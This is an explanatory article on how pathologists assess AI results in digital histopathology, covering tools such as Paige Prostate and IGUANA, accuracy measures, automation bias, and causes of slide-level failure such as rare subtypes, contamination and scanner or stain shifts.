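# How pathologists judge AI results: telling when an output is plausible and when to investigate further

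## What an AI result in pathology is and what it leaves the pathologist to decide

Pathology is the study of disease through tissue, cells and body fluids. A histopathologist works with tissue. A surgeon or another doctor removes a sample, laboratory staff turn it into thin stained slices on glass slides, and the histopathologist examines the slices and writes a report. For most cancers, the report establishes whether the patient has the disease, what type it is and how aggressive it looks, and the choice of treatment depends on these findings.

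Many pathology departments now scan their slides and read them on a screen instead of through a microscope, which means software can analyse the images too. AI programs mark suspicious areas, grade tumours, count cells and estimate a patient's risk. The pathologist still signs the report and is responsible for it. The Royal College of Pathologists' submission to the British parliament, *House of Lords Science & Technology Committee consultation* (2026), treats AI output as one more source of diagnostic information, which a human expert has to combine with the rest. The pathologist therefore has to decide whether to believe each result and whether to investigate further before signing.

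### From tissue to output

When a doctor suspects that a man has prostate cancer, a urologist takes a set of needle cores, each a thin thread of tissue. The laboratory fixes the cores in formalin and embeds them in a block of paraffin wax. A technician shaves sections from the block, lays them on glass and stains them, usually with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which turns cell nuclei blue and most other structures pink. Much of the tissue stays in the block, so a pathologist in doubt can ask for sections from further in (deeper levels) or for immunohistochemistry, a stain that uses antibodies to show whether cells carry a given protein.

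A scanner then photographs the slide piece by piece and stitches the pieces into a whole slide image, a file of one to three gigabytes at high magnification. A barcode ties the image to the patient's case. Staff check the scans for focus, colour, missing tissue and debris (Li, *Digital Pathology and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Some faults affect the software but not a human reader. *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* (Matzko, Kucukgoz and colleagues, 2026), a review of the tools on the market, gives the example of MSIntuit, a program for colorectal cancer. The program's slide check caught blurred regions that pathologists could not see, and the program did worse without it. Leica Biosystems, a scanner manufacturer, now has US clearance for AI-assisted quality control (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Clearance to Leica Biosystems' Digital Pathology Products*,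 2026).

The image is too large for a model to process at once, so the software discards the empty glass and cuts the tissue into small square tiles. A neural network called a feature extractor then reduces each tile to a list of numbers. In STAMP, an open-source research pipeline, the extractor reduces the 150,528 colour values in a tile of 224 by 224 pixels to 768 numbers. The extractor is often a foundation model trained on a great many unlabelled slides. A second network combines the tiles into one result for the slide. With a method called multiple instance learning, developers can train this network using only each slide's overall diagnosis, so nobody has to outline the tumour. The result can depend on a small share of the tiles. MSIntuit, for example, scores every tile but computes its result from only the ten highest and ten lowest scores, even when the slide has thousands of tiles.

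The AI usually produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the screen shows "suspicious". Researchers who validated Galen Second Read, a prostate program from the Israeli company Ibex, called its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". The viewer displays the result, often with a heatmap that colours the highest-scoring tiles. The pathologist considers this alongside the tissue, the clinical history and any further tests, then writes and signs the diagnosis.

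### What the software can report

The simplest AI result is a detection. Paige Prostate, for example, marks the spot on a prostate biopsy most likely to contain cancer, and the pathologist can examine it.

Other programs assign a class or a grade. DeepDx Prostate assigns a Gleason grade, which describes how far the glands of a prostate cancer have lost their normal architecture. Grading is harder than detection for both people and software. Matzko and colleagues report the program's agreement with a reference panel as Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The program scored 0.91 on cancer versus no cancer and 0.56 on the exact grade. Two expert pathologists scored 0.73 on the grade against the same panel. When kappa was weighted to penalise large disagreements more than small ones, the program scored 0.89 and the experts 0.94, so most of the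 disagreements were probably small.

An AI count or percentage replaces an estimate that pathologists otherwise make by eye. Lunit SCOPE PD-L1 finds the tumour cells on an immunohistochemistry slide and reports what share of them carry PD-L1, a protein that helps doctors choose patients for immunotherapy. In a validation on 430 slides, its agreement with three pathologists was 85.7% for scores below 1% and 89.3% for scores from 1% to 49%, but fell to 52.4% for scores of 50% and above, a drop that an overall accuracy figure would not show.

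Other AI tools predict a test result or a patient's outcome. MSIntuit uses an ordinary H&E slide to predict the result of a molecular test for microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair that about 15% of colorectal cancer patients have. ArteraAI Prostate uses the biopsy image to estimate outcomes such as the ten-year risk of distant metastasis, according to CAP TODAY's *ArteraAI Prostate gets breakthrough device designation* (2025). A pathologist cannot confirm either prediction just by looking at the tissue.

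Finally, some systems generate text. PathChat, a language model adapted to pathology, answers typed questions about slide images. One paragraph of its output may contain several claims, and the pathologist has to judge each separately.

### Where the software sits in the workflow

The same program can affect a diagnosis differently depending on when the pathologist sees its result.

Software used as a first reader examines the slides before any person does, and its output determines what the person sees or in what order. Hologic's Genius system for cervical screening, which examines loose cells rather than tissue, assembles a gallery of the images most relevant to the diagnosis. Reviewers in one evaluation needed 37 to 77 seconds per slide, compared with three to five minutes with a light-microscope system. They presumably saved time by not searching the rest of the slide, so an abnormal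 cell missing from the gallery may never be seen by a person.

Software can also run while the pathologist reads the slides. Visiopharm's metastasis app, for example, outlines possible tumour deposits in lymph nodes. After a trial in Utrecht, the centre stopped routine immunohistochemistry on breast cancer patients' sentinel nodes (the first nodes a tumour drains to) and relied on the app instead. It still used immunohistochemistry to check negative results in patients treated before surgery.

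An AI tool used as a second reader gives its result after the pathologist has formed an opinion. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, authorised the AI software Paige Prostate in 2021 as an adjunct to the pathologist's own review. RAPS's *FDA OKs new pathology AI software, launches AI-enabled device database* quotes the agency's description of a tool that marks an area for further review in case the initial reading missed it. In the supporting study, 16 pathologists read 527 slide images, 171 of them with cancer. CAP TODAY's *Paige Prostate software receives FDA approval* (2021) reports an average gain in detection of 7.3%.

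A second reading by AI catches real errors but also raises many false alarms. Galen Second Read reviewed 4,385 cases that pathologists had called benign and raised a cancer alert on 1,733 of them, about 40%. Of those alerts, 128, or roughly one in fourteen, led to revisions of reports that would otherwise have gone uncorrected.

The remaining possibility is for software to report normal cases without a pathologist. Matzko and colleagues mention this only as a prospect for non-malignant cases. The authorised systems they found all keep a human in the loop.

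Regulators have authorised fewer AI tools than the volume of research might suggest. Matzko and colleagues, whose search closed in February 2026, found four tools for whole slide images with FDA authorisation: Paige Prostate, Ibex's prostate program, ArteraAI Prostate and the Hologic system. They discuss at least nine with the CE mark, which the European Union requires for sale. A British register cited by the Royal College of Pathologists lists 26 approved products, mostly for breast and prostate, and only half have publicly available evidence of clinical validation. European approvals are hard to search, which probably explains part of the difference between the counts. Neither count includes everything in use, since US laboratories may run software they developed themselves, without FDA authorisation.

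The tools are also narrow. According to the *World Health Organization classification of tumours of the breast 6th edition 2026*, commercial programs for breast pathology can detect tumour, count dividing cells, help with grading and find lymph node metastases, but no single tool covers every element of a report. Regulatory clearance typically establishes that a tool is safe and performs as intended within a defined use, according to *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* (2026), but its value to a given laboratory depends on how the laboratory prepares slides, which patients it sees and what happens after the result.

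### What counts as a correct result

Sensitivity and specificity are two of the four measures of how often a yes-or-no result is correct. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the test clears. In a blind validation on 600 patients, MSIntuit, which tests for microsatellite instability in colorectal cancer, had a sensitivity of 96% to 98% and a specificity of 46% to 47%. Among 1,000 patients with colorectal cancer, about 150 (the usual 15%) would have microsatellite instability. At the lower figures, MSIntuit would flag 144 of those 150 and miss 6, and it would clear 391 of the other 850 and wrongly flag 459.

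A pathologist with a result on the screen needs to know how likely it is to be correct. Of the 603 positive results in this example, 144 are correct, a positive predictive value of 24%. Of the 397 negative results, 391 are correct, a negative predictive value of 98.5%. Both values would change if the condition were rarer or more common. A negative result from this program is therefore good evidence that the condition is absent, while a positive result is little more than a reason to do the laboratory test. This fits the program's intended role, which is to spare some patients the test.

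It also matters whether an accuracy figure refers to slides or to patients. In the FDA evidence for Ibex's prostate program, the software working alone had a specificity of 91.6% per slide but only 46.9% per case. A prostate case has many slides, and a false alarm on any one of them flags the whole case. If false alarms occurred at random, having nine benign slides per case would reduce specificity from 91.6% per slide to about 45% per case.

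All these figures depend on a reference standard, which is the diagnosis or measurement that the evaluators treat as correct. For a predicted molecular test result, it can be the result of the molecular test itself, and for a predicted outcome, it is what happened to the patient. For most other tasks, it is usually a pathologist's diagnosis, as *Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology* (Evans and Snead, 2024) points out.

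The reference is therefore less solid than the word suggests. In a study of Ibex's program for HER2, a protein that guides breast cancer treatment, the reference scores came from five international experts, who agreed with one another 72.4% of the time. The program's standalone accuracy of 92.1% was measured against that panel's consensus. Sometimes the reference is wrong. Evans and Snead describe a program that sorted colon biopsies into normal and abnormal. When its developers reviewed the false positives with the highest confidence scores, they found that the software had classified several of the biopsies correctly and the dataset labels were wrong.

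Pathologists also disagree with each other in ordinary practice. In a College of American Pathologists review of 116 studies, cited by Evans and Snead, the median rate at which a second pathologist's review differed from the original report was 18.3%, and the rate for major discrepancies was 5.9%. "Major" is a loose term here, since the reviewers counted 81 definitions of it.

Individual rates range very widely, mostly because of which cases people review and how:

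- Pathology departments in Wigan and Salford, in England, identified 26 discrepant cases among 38,824 specimens, or 0.06%, as *An Analysis of Diagnostic Discrepancies in the Pathology Departments* (2025) records.
- The College of American Pathologists' *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction* (2026), a guideline update, gives error rates from 0.1% to 10.0%.
- At a cancer hospital in eastern India, reviewers had a major disagreement with the original diagnosis in 117 of 700 cases (17%), according to *Impact of review of histopathology specimens at a tertiary oncology hospital* (2022).
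- Specialists at a regional melanoma unit differed from the first opinion in 68 of 121 cases (56%), as *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists* (2021) reports.

The English figure covers discrepancies that came to light across the whole workload, while the Indian and melanoma figures come from specialist centres reviewing suspected or known tumours. None of them is a general error rate for pathologists, and a discrepancy does not prove that the first reader was wrong. Many discrepancies make no difference to treatment. In one study of missed lesions on prostate biopsies, cited by Evans and Snead, reviewers found 87 errors among 3,251 patients, and 15 of those errors would definitely have changed the patient's care.

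### Accepting and rejecting

Put a fallible program and a fallible pathologist together on one case and there are four possible outcomes.

| | Pathologist accepts the result | Pathologist rejects the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Software right** | Correct result enters the report | Under-reliance: a correct result is lost |
| **Software wrong** | Over-reliance: the error enters the report | Error caught |

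A pathologist who signs out a slide as benign because the software flagged nothing has accepted an AI result. Even when the pathologist catches an AI error, the report may still be wrong. If there are five possible grades, a pathologist can rightly reject one wrong grade and then write down another wrong one.

The pathologist signing a report cannot tell which row of the table the case belongs to, but can judge whether the result is plausible, meaning consistent with the tissue, the patient's case and the conditions in which the software was tested. A plausible result may still be wrong. The pathologist can also postpone the choice and investigate by ordering deeper levels or immunohistochemistry, or by asking a colleague.

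The two kinds of mistake rarely do equal harm. Evans and Snead note that a false alarm from a cancer detector mostly takes up review time, while a missed cancer may leave the patient untreated. Misses also vary in seriousness. In one study, Paige Prostate missed adenocarcinoma in five cores. Four came from patients with cancer in another core, and the fifth came from a patient already under surveillance for low-volume disease. The software also missed several cores with atypical glands. A urologist would not treat on that finding, but a pathologist who sees it may order further levels or stains that sometimes reveal cancer.

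False alarms can also lead to under-reliance. A pathologist who dismissed all 1,733 of Galen Second Read's alerts without reading them would have been correct about 93% of the time, but would have left all 128 reports unrevised.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output in place of one's own search for evidence. It causes errors of commission, in which the pathologist follows a wrong result, such as reporting cancer because the software marked benign glands as cancer. It also causes errors of omission, in which the pathologist misses something because the software did not flag it, such as a small tumour focus they would have found unaided.

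Over-reliance means that a pathologist accepted a wrong AI result, and automation bias is only one possible cause. A pathologist may study the glands with full attention and still make the same mistake as the software, perhaps because the glands look malignant. The signed report would be the same in either case. To tell the two causes apart, researchers have to compare how pathologists read with and without the software, because testing the software alone can't separate them.

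## Why a model that works well fails on particular slides

An accuracy figure is an average over a set of test slides, but a program's errors usually cluster in particular lesions, in tissue the developers did not plan for, and on slides from laboratories they never sampled. A pathologist who knows where a program tends to fail can sometimes recognise a risky slide before looking at the result, but other risky slides show no visible warning sign.

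### The errors of one colon biopsy program

The program IGUANA sorts colon and rectal biopsies into normal and abnormal. Its developers intend laboratories to report the normal ones automatically, without a pathologist reviewing the slide. The program finds the glands, treats them as points in a network and computes 25 features, such as the shape of the glands, the appearance of their nuclei and the density of cells between them. Its AUROC was 0.98 on its main test set and averaged 0.97 on three external datasets. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen abnormal slide above a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

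In *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors*, Evans, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) examined the abnormal slides that IGUANA had classified as normal in the main test set of 5,054 slides from 2,080 British patients. They excluded ten of the 230 slides because they came from the small bowel or were normal slides with the wrong label. The remaining 220 false negatives made up 4.4% of all slides, and 7.9% of patients had at least one. Both percentages understate how often IGUANA misses disease when it is present, because 58% of the slides were normal and could not produce a miss. IGUANA missed 10.4% of the abnormal slides.

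The study is not independent of the tool. Simon Graham, one of its authors, also led the 2023 paper that introduced IGUANA, and the authors' affiliations include Histofy, a company in Coventry. This matters most for the ratings of harm, which depend on judgement.

A consultant pathologist and a trainee reviewed 218 of the missed slides, knowing the original diagnosis. They found the following:

| What IGUANA missed | Slides |
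|---|---|
| Active or chronic inflammation without granulomas | 90 |
| Granulomas, with or without other inflammation | 18 |
| Microscopic colitis (11 collagenous, 10 lymphocytic) | 21 |
| Hyperplastic polyp, usual type | 20 |
| Hyperplastic polyp, goblet-cell-rich type | 11 |
| Low-grade adenoma (12 tubular, 1 tubulovillous) | 13 |
| Possible polyp, for which the reviewers would have cut deeper levels | 16 |
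| Malignant or dysplastic cells in one fragment, possibly contamination | 4 |
| Spirochaetosis (bacteria coating the surface) | 3 |
| Ulceration | 2 |
| Ischaemic colitis | 2 |
| Adenocarcinoma with signet ring cells | 1 |
| Seven other findings, such as lipoma and melanosis coli, one slide each | 7 |
| Normal, or a trivial abnormality | 10 |

Poor image quality explains very few of these errors. The reviewers rated only 6 of the 218 slides as poor, because of blur, folds or thick sections. Their most common comment on the difficult slides was that the abnormality covered a small area. Some of the missed inflammation was mild, but several slides showed features that IGUANA should be able to detect, and the researchers could not explain why it missed them.

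A clinical team estimated the harm that would have followed if the laboratory had reported the missed slides as normal, as the program had. They could do this properly for 129 patients, for whom IGUANA had read every biopsy from the colonoscopy. For 114 of them (88.4%), the miss would have made no difference to care. Ten would have suffered minimal harm (such as a delay of less than three months), three minor harm, one moderate harm and one major harm. The team also rated each missed slide as if it were the patient's only one, and judged that 57.1% of the slides would then have led to harm, most of it minimal.

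Most of the gap comes from the other biopsies. An endoscopist investigating colitis takes several samples, so if IGUANA misses the inflammation in one but flags it in five others, a pathologist still reviews the case and makes the diagnosis. Other biopsies protected patients in 40 instances. In another 39, the missed lesion was a low-risk polyp that the endoscopist had already removed, which should be harmless however one counts. The switch from patients to slides contributes little, since the 15 harmed patients had 27 missed slides, or 15% of the 177 slides in the fully reviewable cases. The 88.4% figure comes from patients who mostly had several biopsies, so it shouldn't reassure anyone about a patient who had only one.

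### Tissue and findings outside the tool's scope

A classifier with two possible answers gives one of them for any image it receives. IGUANA, for example, will call a small-bowel biopsy either normal or abnormal colon. *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* (2023) gives the example of an immunohistochemistry image submitted to a model trained only on H&E slides. A pathologist can easily spot this kind of mismatch if they know what the tool is for.

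Failures are harder to recognise when the model is designed for the tissue but not for the finding. IGUANA's developers did not train it to detect granulomas, which are clusters of immune cells called histiocytes. On one slide with a granuloma, the program's coloured overlay marked histiocytes as stromal cells, the ordinary supporting cells of the tissue. Its model of the slide also did not include spirochaetosis or ulceration. A pathologist who looks at the tissue may well see these lesions, but can't tell from a "normal" result that the program was not designed to detect them.

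A tool can also end up outside its intended scope when specimens are collected or handled differently from those it was trained on. Irmakci, Nateghi and colleagues (2023), in *Tissue contamination challenges the credibility of machine learning models*, note that their hospital puts placental membranes and umbilical cord in separate blocks. A model trained on its membrane slides would have had no examples of cord, so its output at a hospital that combines the two would be unpredictable. Urologists used to take most prostate biopsies through the rectum but increasingly go through the skin of the perineum, so the stray fragments the needle picks up are now more likely to be skin than bowel.

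### Rare subtypes inside a common diagnosis

Suppose a model detects 98% of ordinary colon cancers and none of a subtype that makes up 1% of the total. Its overall sensitivity for colon cancer is still 97%. Researchers call this problem hidden stratification, where results reported for a whole class hide subtypes on which the model does much worse.

The signet ring carcinoma that IGUANA missed may be an example. In this cancer, a large drop of mucin fills each malignant cell and pushes the nucleus to one side. A program that measures glands probably has little to measure when the tumour consists mainly of such cells. Evans and colleagues offer the unusual morphology only as a possible reason for the miss, and one slide can't establish it.

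Hyperplastic polyps usually have a serrated (saw-toothed) gland outline, and IGUANA relied on that outline to detect them. Goblet-cell-rich polyps, a subtype with few serrations or none, made up 11 of the 31 hyperplastic polyps it missed. A pathologist who recognises the subtype has a reason to distrust the result, even though it looks like any other result.

Training labels can leave most cases of a lesion type unnamed. Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*, studied BRACS, a public collection of 547 breast slides. Each slide's label names only the most severe lesion on it. Atypical ductal hyperplasia (ADH), a growth that often leads to surgery because it lies between benign change and early cancer, often occurs beside a more severe lesion. Only 39% of the slides with annotated ADH carried the ADH label,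 so most of the ADH tissue used in training is labelled as another disease.

The researchers built classifiers on four foundation models. The average AUROC for sorting slides into benign, atypical and malignant was 0.86 to 0.88, but the classifiers recognised only 22% of the ADH slides and called 35% of them benign. ADH still pushed the models' output towards malignancy after the researchers removed 75 malignant slides with atypical lesions from the training set, so labelling does not fully explain the problem. In an earlier study that Hernandez and colleagues cite, pathologists matched the reference diagnosis in about half of the atypical cases, compared with more than nine in ten invasive cancers. Some of the classifiers' errors may therefore be disagreements with unreliable labels.

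All four models misclassified the same 40% of atypical slides, compared with 6% of benign and 12% of malignant ones. If a laboratory checked one program against another built on a different foundation model, the two would often give the same wrong answer.

### Small lesions on large slides

A program that scores tiles has to combine thousands of scores into one result, and a small lesion can have almost no effect on that result. In the atypical slides that Hernandez and colleagues examined, the lesion covered a median of 0.17% of the slide, or about 10 tiles in 6,000. If those 10 tiles score 0.95 for abnormality and the rest score 0.02, the plain average is 0.022, compared with 0.020 for a slide with no lesion.

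Developers know this, and many use an attention mechanism, which learns to give some tiles more weight than others. If each lesion tile counts 50 times as much as a background tile, the result in this example rises to 0.09. That is much better, but it would still fall below most thresholds. (Real attention models combine lists of features rather than finished scores, though the arithmetic works in a similar way.)

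IGUANA classified a slide containing a low-grade adenoma as normal because the rest of the tissue was normal. Its overlay still coloured the small dysplastic area red, so the pathologist would see a red patch that contradicts the slide-level result. In another case, the dysplastic fragment was so small that the program left it out of its map of the slide, and the pathologist would see a piece of tissue with no colouring.

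The highest attention weights don't reliably fall on the lesion either. In the breast study, lesion tiles usually got more weight than other tiles, but in 60% to 73% of the atypical slides, none of the 16 tiles with the most weight lay inside the lesion. When the researchers digitally inserted regions of flat epithelial atypia, another intermediate lesion, those regions affected the output less as more benign tissue was added around them.

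Finding the lesion was the smaller part of the problem, though. When the researchers gave the models only the tiles from the lesion, the models got better at telling benign from atypical but not at finer distinctions, such as ADH from carcinoma in situ. Separate classifiers, each trained on labelled lesions to make a single distinction, did improve on these. Better localisation accounted for only about a quarter of the total gain. So a program can misclassify a lesion even when its heatmap marks the right place.

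Tile size may contribute to errors in separating atypical ductal hyperplasia (ADH) from low-grade carcinoma in situ. The two have the same cells and architecture, and pathologists separate them by extent, at about 2 mm or two duct spaces. A 224-pixel tile at the magnification used here spans roughly 0.11 mm, so no single tile shows the lesion's extent and the model has to reconstruct it from many.

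Pathologists also miss focal lesions, but they can ask for deeper levels, as the IGUANA reviewers would have done for the 16 possible polyps. The program's output was based only on the slide it was given.

### Damaged tissue and tissue from another patient

A fold doubles the thickness of the section and darkens it. Crushing smears the nuclei into streaks, and blur removes the fine detail of the chromatin. Each changes the tile's pixels without changing the disease. Irmakci and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers simulated blur, folds, crush, threads and pen marks on clean images. The models misclassified more tiles as the damage became more severe. Adding damaged images to the training set made the models more robust without making them worse on clean images.

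By contrast, the reviewers found poor quality in under 3% of IGUANA's misses, so artefacts are probably a minor cause of missed disease in reasonably well-prepared colon biopsies. But the reviewers judged quality by eye, so they would have missed the kind of blur that affected MSIntuit, which pathologists could not see.

Tangential cuts are a different problem because the image can be sharp. The blade grazes the wall of a gland instead of crossing it, so a single layer of cells can appear to be several. This looks like the crowding that pathologists and software associate with dysplasia or cancer. The simulations that Irmakci and colleagues list do not include tangential cuts, and how these cuts affect software remains an open question.

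Researchers have tested experimentally how stray tissue affects AI models. Tissue from one patient can reach another patient's slide on a dirty cutting tool, in a shared processing bath or in the water bath where technicians float the sections. Studies cited by Irmakci and colleagues found contaminants on up to 3% of slides, averaging 1 square millimetre in size. About 0.4% of the contaminants carried a high risk of misdiagnosis. A laboratory that makes a million slides a year would therefore have up to 30,000 contaminated slides, with a high risk of misdiagnosis on about 120 of them. Pathologists learn early in training to recognise and ignore such fragments, and only one of 276 misdiagnosis lawsuits in one review involved a stray fragment.

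The researchers trained four models, three for the placenta and one for prostate cancer, and then added tiles from other tissues to the test slides. They left the patient's own tiles intact, so all the diagnostic information was still there. Every model got worse with at least one contaminant:

- A model for detecting diseased blood vessels in placental membranes had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.74. One tile of prostate for every 100 tiles of placenta reduced it to 0.69, and ten tiles reduced it almost to chance.
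- The average error of a model that estimates gestational age rose from under two weeks to almost seven when the researchers added 30 tiles of bladder per 100.
- A model that classifies placental lesions began to mistake normal slides for intervillous thrombi, which are clots, when the researchers added blood.
- The prostate model called 97% of benign biopsies cancer after the addition of just 0.033 square millimetres of bladder tumour.

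That last result is a worst case, because the researchers picked the tiles that the model gave the most attention. They also used only one slide per contaminant and older feature extractors trained on everyday photographs, so a current commercial program may behave differently. Even so, the area is only about a thirtieth of the area of the average contaminant.

The direction of the error was hard to predict. In the blood-vessel model, contamination with bladder or small bowel caused false positives, while blood and prostate caused false negatives. Contaminants often received more attention per tile than the patient's own tissue, so if the viewer displays an attention heatmap, the stray fragment may be one of the brightest areas, and a pathologist can see that it doesn't belong.

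IGUANA made the opposite error on four slides, missing a malignant or dysplastic fragment that the reviewers suspected was contamination. A pathologist would want to know about these fragments but would not want to base the patient's diagnosis on them.

### A new laboratory, scanner or patient group

Distribution shift is a difference between the slides in a model's training set and those it now receives. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) lists tissue processing, staining reagents and scanners as the technical causes. A pathologist adapts to a slightly pinker slide almost without noticing, but the color difference changes every pixel value that a neural network takes as input.

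*Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026) describes a model that identifies how a laboratory fixed the tissue. Its accuracy was 89% on the developers' own test set, which was scanned on a Leica machine, 81% on images from another Leica model, 56% on images from a Philips scanner and 50% on images from a 3DHISTECH scanner. The hospitals also differed, so the scanner may not explain the whole drop. The AUROC was still 0.72 on both the Philips and 3DHISTECH images, which means the model ranked slides better than chance, but the threshold that had worked on the developers' test set no longer separated the fixation types.

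Hernandez and colleagues found the same failure in breast classifiers. They set a triage threshold on the BRACS slides, where specificity was 0.48 to 0.53. At a second hospital, the same threshold gave a specificity of only 0.00 to 0.07, because differences in the images moved the scores of benign slides closer to those of real lesions. The three-class AUROC barely changed, at 0.82 to 0.86. A pathologist at that hospital would find nothing odd about any one slide, but after a week might notice that the software flags almost every slide.

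#### Foundation models and the hospital of origin

Developers hoped that foundation models, with their enormous training sets, would learn to disregard such differences. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of them on 2,000 tiles from five cancer types and five medical centres. Tiles for which a model produces similar lists of numbers are "neighbours". For every tile, the researchers took the 50 nearest neighbours and calculated:

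robustness index = (neighbours with the same cancer type) ÷ (neighbours from the same centre)

If the average tile has 30 neighbours with its cancer type and 40 from its centre, the index is 0.75, which means the model groups tiles more by centre than by disease. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. A simple classifier using the models' numerical outputs could identify the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy, but the cancer type with only about 70% to 80%.

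The researchers also linked this to errors by examining the neighbours that led models to confuse breast and colon cancer. By chance, a fifth of these neighbours would have come from the same centre as the misclassified tile. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest neighbours did.

De Jong later joined the Berlin company Aignostics, which developed a larger benchmark, PathoROB, with the research institute BIFOLD and others. According to the institute's announcement in June 2026, PathoROB covers 20 models, 34 medical centres and around 100,000 tiles. The hospital could be identified from the numbers the models produced with 88% to 98% accuracy, and none of the models was fully robust. Aignostics has a commercial interest in the benchmark, which it uses to promote its own foundation model, Atlas 2.

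PathoROB's index uses a different formula. It ignores neighbours that match the tile in both diagnosis and hospital, or in neither, because they show nothing about which of the two matters more. What remains is the share of informative neighbours that have the same diagnosis and come from a different hospital. This index runs from 0 to 1, so Virchow2's 1.2 on the old scale can't be compared with its 0.86 on the new one. Li, Amidi and colleagues (2026), in *HERO*, a report on a foundation model from the company Caris Life Sciences, collected the published PathoROB scores. De Jong and colleagues state the original index for four of the same models:

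| Model | Original index | PathoROB index, average | PathoROB index, breast cancer dataset only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| UNI2 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| UNI | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.02 |

The order is the same in every column, but the gaps vary widely between datasets. HERO averaged 0.89 in its developers' own measurements.

#### What the index means for a diagnosis

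A model can encode which hospital a slide came from without causing diagnostic errors. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found that on the breast cancer dataset, 20 models could separate tumour from normal tissue with a balanced accuracy of 0.93 to 0.99 and identify the hospital with a balanced accuracy of 0.91 to 1.00. A diagnostic program built on such a model could in principle use only the information about tumour.

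If one hospital supplies mostly cancers to the training set and another mostly benign tissue, the model learns to use each hospital's staining as a shortcut to the diagnosis. The shortcut fails when a cancer arrives from the second hospital. BIFOLD describes a model that confidently labelled a plainly malignant tile as normal because it came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue.

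Grisi and colleagues tested how well such measures predict this failure. They deliberately tied hospital to diagnosis in the training data and recorded how much each model's performance fell. On hospitals in the training data, performance fell less for models that scored better on the group's own robustness measure, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93. PathoROB's index did about as well there. On hospitals absent from the training data, the correlations for the group's measure were weaker, at 0.64 to 0.85. These measures are useful for choosing a foundation model, though Grisi and colleagues say theirs doesn't replace testing at outside hospitals.

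However, a better index doesn't guarantee better diagnoses. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes extra training that raised Phikon-v2's PathoROB index from 0.47 to 0.84. Across the seven models that received this training, accuracy on the benchmark's own classification test changed by at most half a percentage point, though results on other tests improved, including a set of slide-level tasks. In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025), a prostate grading benchmark, HistoEncoder most strongly encoded which slide a tile came from, but it was also the most accurate model on new slides, at 60%. Virchow2, which had the best index in de Jong's study, reached 47%. All seven models in this benchmark were 20 to 27 percentage points less accurate on a new slide than on unseen tiles from a slide they had trained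 on, even though every slide came from the same hospital. The benchmark has only nine slides, so the ranking could easily change with more.

An average also cannot be applied to the individual case on the screen. Even for Virchow2, Grisi and colleagues found that 13% of tiles in the breast cancer dataset were no closer to matching tissue from other hospitals than to different tissue from the same hospital. A pathologist who learns that a program is built on a model with a low index has reason to ask how the program performed on local slides, but the index doesn't help determine whether a particular biopsy contains cancer.

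#### Scanners, stains and patients

Scanning the same glass slide on several machines separates the scanner's effect from differences between hospitals and patients. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025), Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues at the company Lunit scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six scanners and predicted a gene mutation from each image. For every specimen in a held-out test set, they divided the standard deviation of the six raw outputs by their mean. The average ratio was between 0.32 and 0.45 for the five foundation models. That is a large spread for identical tissue, but it doesn't show how many patients would get a different answer, because an output can change a lot without crossing the decision threshold. Extra training on matched scans reduced the ratio for every model, by 8% to 69%.

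A change of stain may affect a model more than a change of scanner. Li and colleagues report a test in which a model has to match images of the same tissue under different conditions. Virchow2 scored 0.61 after a change of scanner and 0.31 after a change of stain, and the other models also scored lower after a change of stain. Part of the difference could come from the tissue itself, because a laboratory can't easily restain a section, so the test uses neighbouring sections, which contain slightly different cells.

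*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (2026) tested seven models on soft tissue tumours, a rare and varied group, under controlled changes of stain and scanner. Several foundation models still performed well, especially when the training set included a few slides with varied staining. But nobody can yet tell a pathologist how pale a slide can be before a model's results become unreliable. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) observe in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* that evaluations rarely trace a drop in performance to a measurable property of the stain.

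Patients also differ between hospitals, which has received much less attention. *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* names age as a variable that could mislead a model without leaving an obvious trace in the image. PathoROB compares hospitals, so a model could do well on it and still perform worse for older patients or for an ethnic group with few slides in the training set. De Jong and colleagues doubt that developers can cleanly remove the hospital's signature afterwards, partly because differences between hospitals are likely to correlate with real differences in their patients' disease.

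### Which causes a pathologist can see

| Cause of failure | Visible cue |
|---|---|
| Wrong tissue or stain for the tool | The specimen doesn't match the tool's stated use |
| Finding the tool has no category for | The lesion is visible, but the overlay ignores it or mislabels its cells |
| Rare subtype of a common diagnosis | Unusual morphology, if the pathologist recognises it; the result looks ordinary |
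| Small lesion diluted by normal tissue | Sometimes a small highlighted area on a slide the program calls normal |
| Fragment too small for the program to include | A piece of tissue with no overlay |
| Lesion located but misnamed | The heatmap is in the right place, but the diagnosis doesn't fit the cells or the extent |
| Folds, crush or obvious blur | The damage itself |
| Slight blur | None for the eye; an automated quality check may detect it |
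| Tangential cut | Glands that look thick or solid where the blade grazed them; the effect on software is unmeasured |
| Tissue from another patient | A fragment that doesn't belong, often highlighted |
| New scanner, stain or laboratory | Often none on a single slide; over many cases, a change in how often the software raises a flag |
| Hospital signature used as a shortcut | None, although the result may contradict obvious morphology |
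| Patient group with few training slides | None on the slide |
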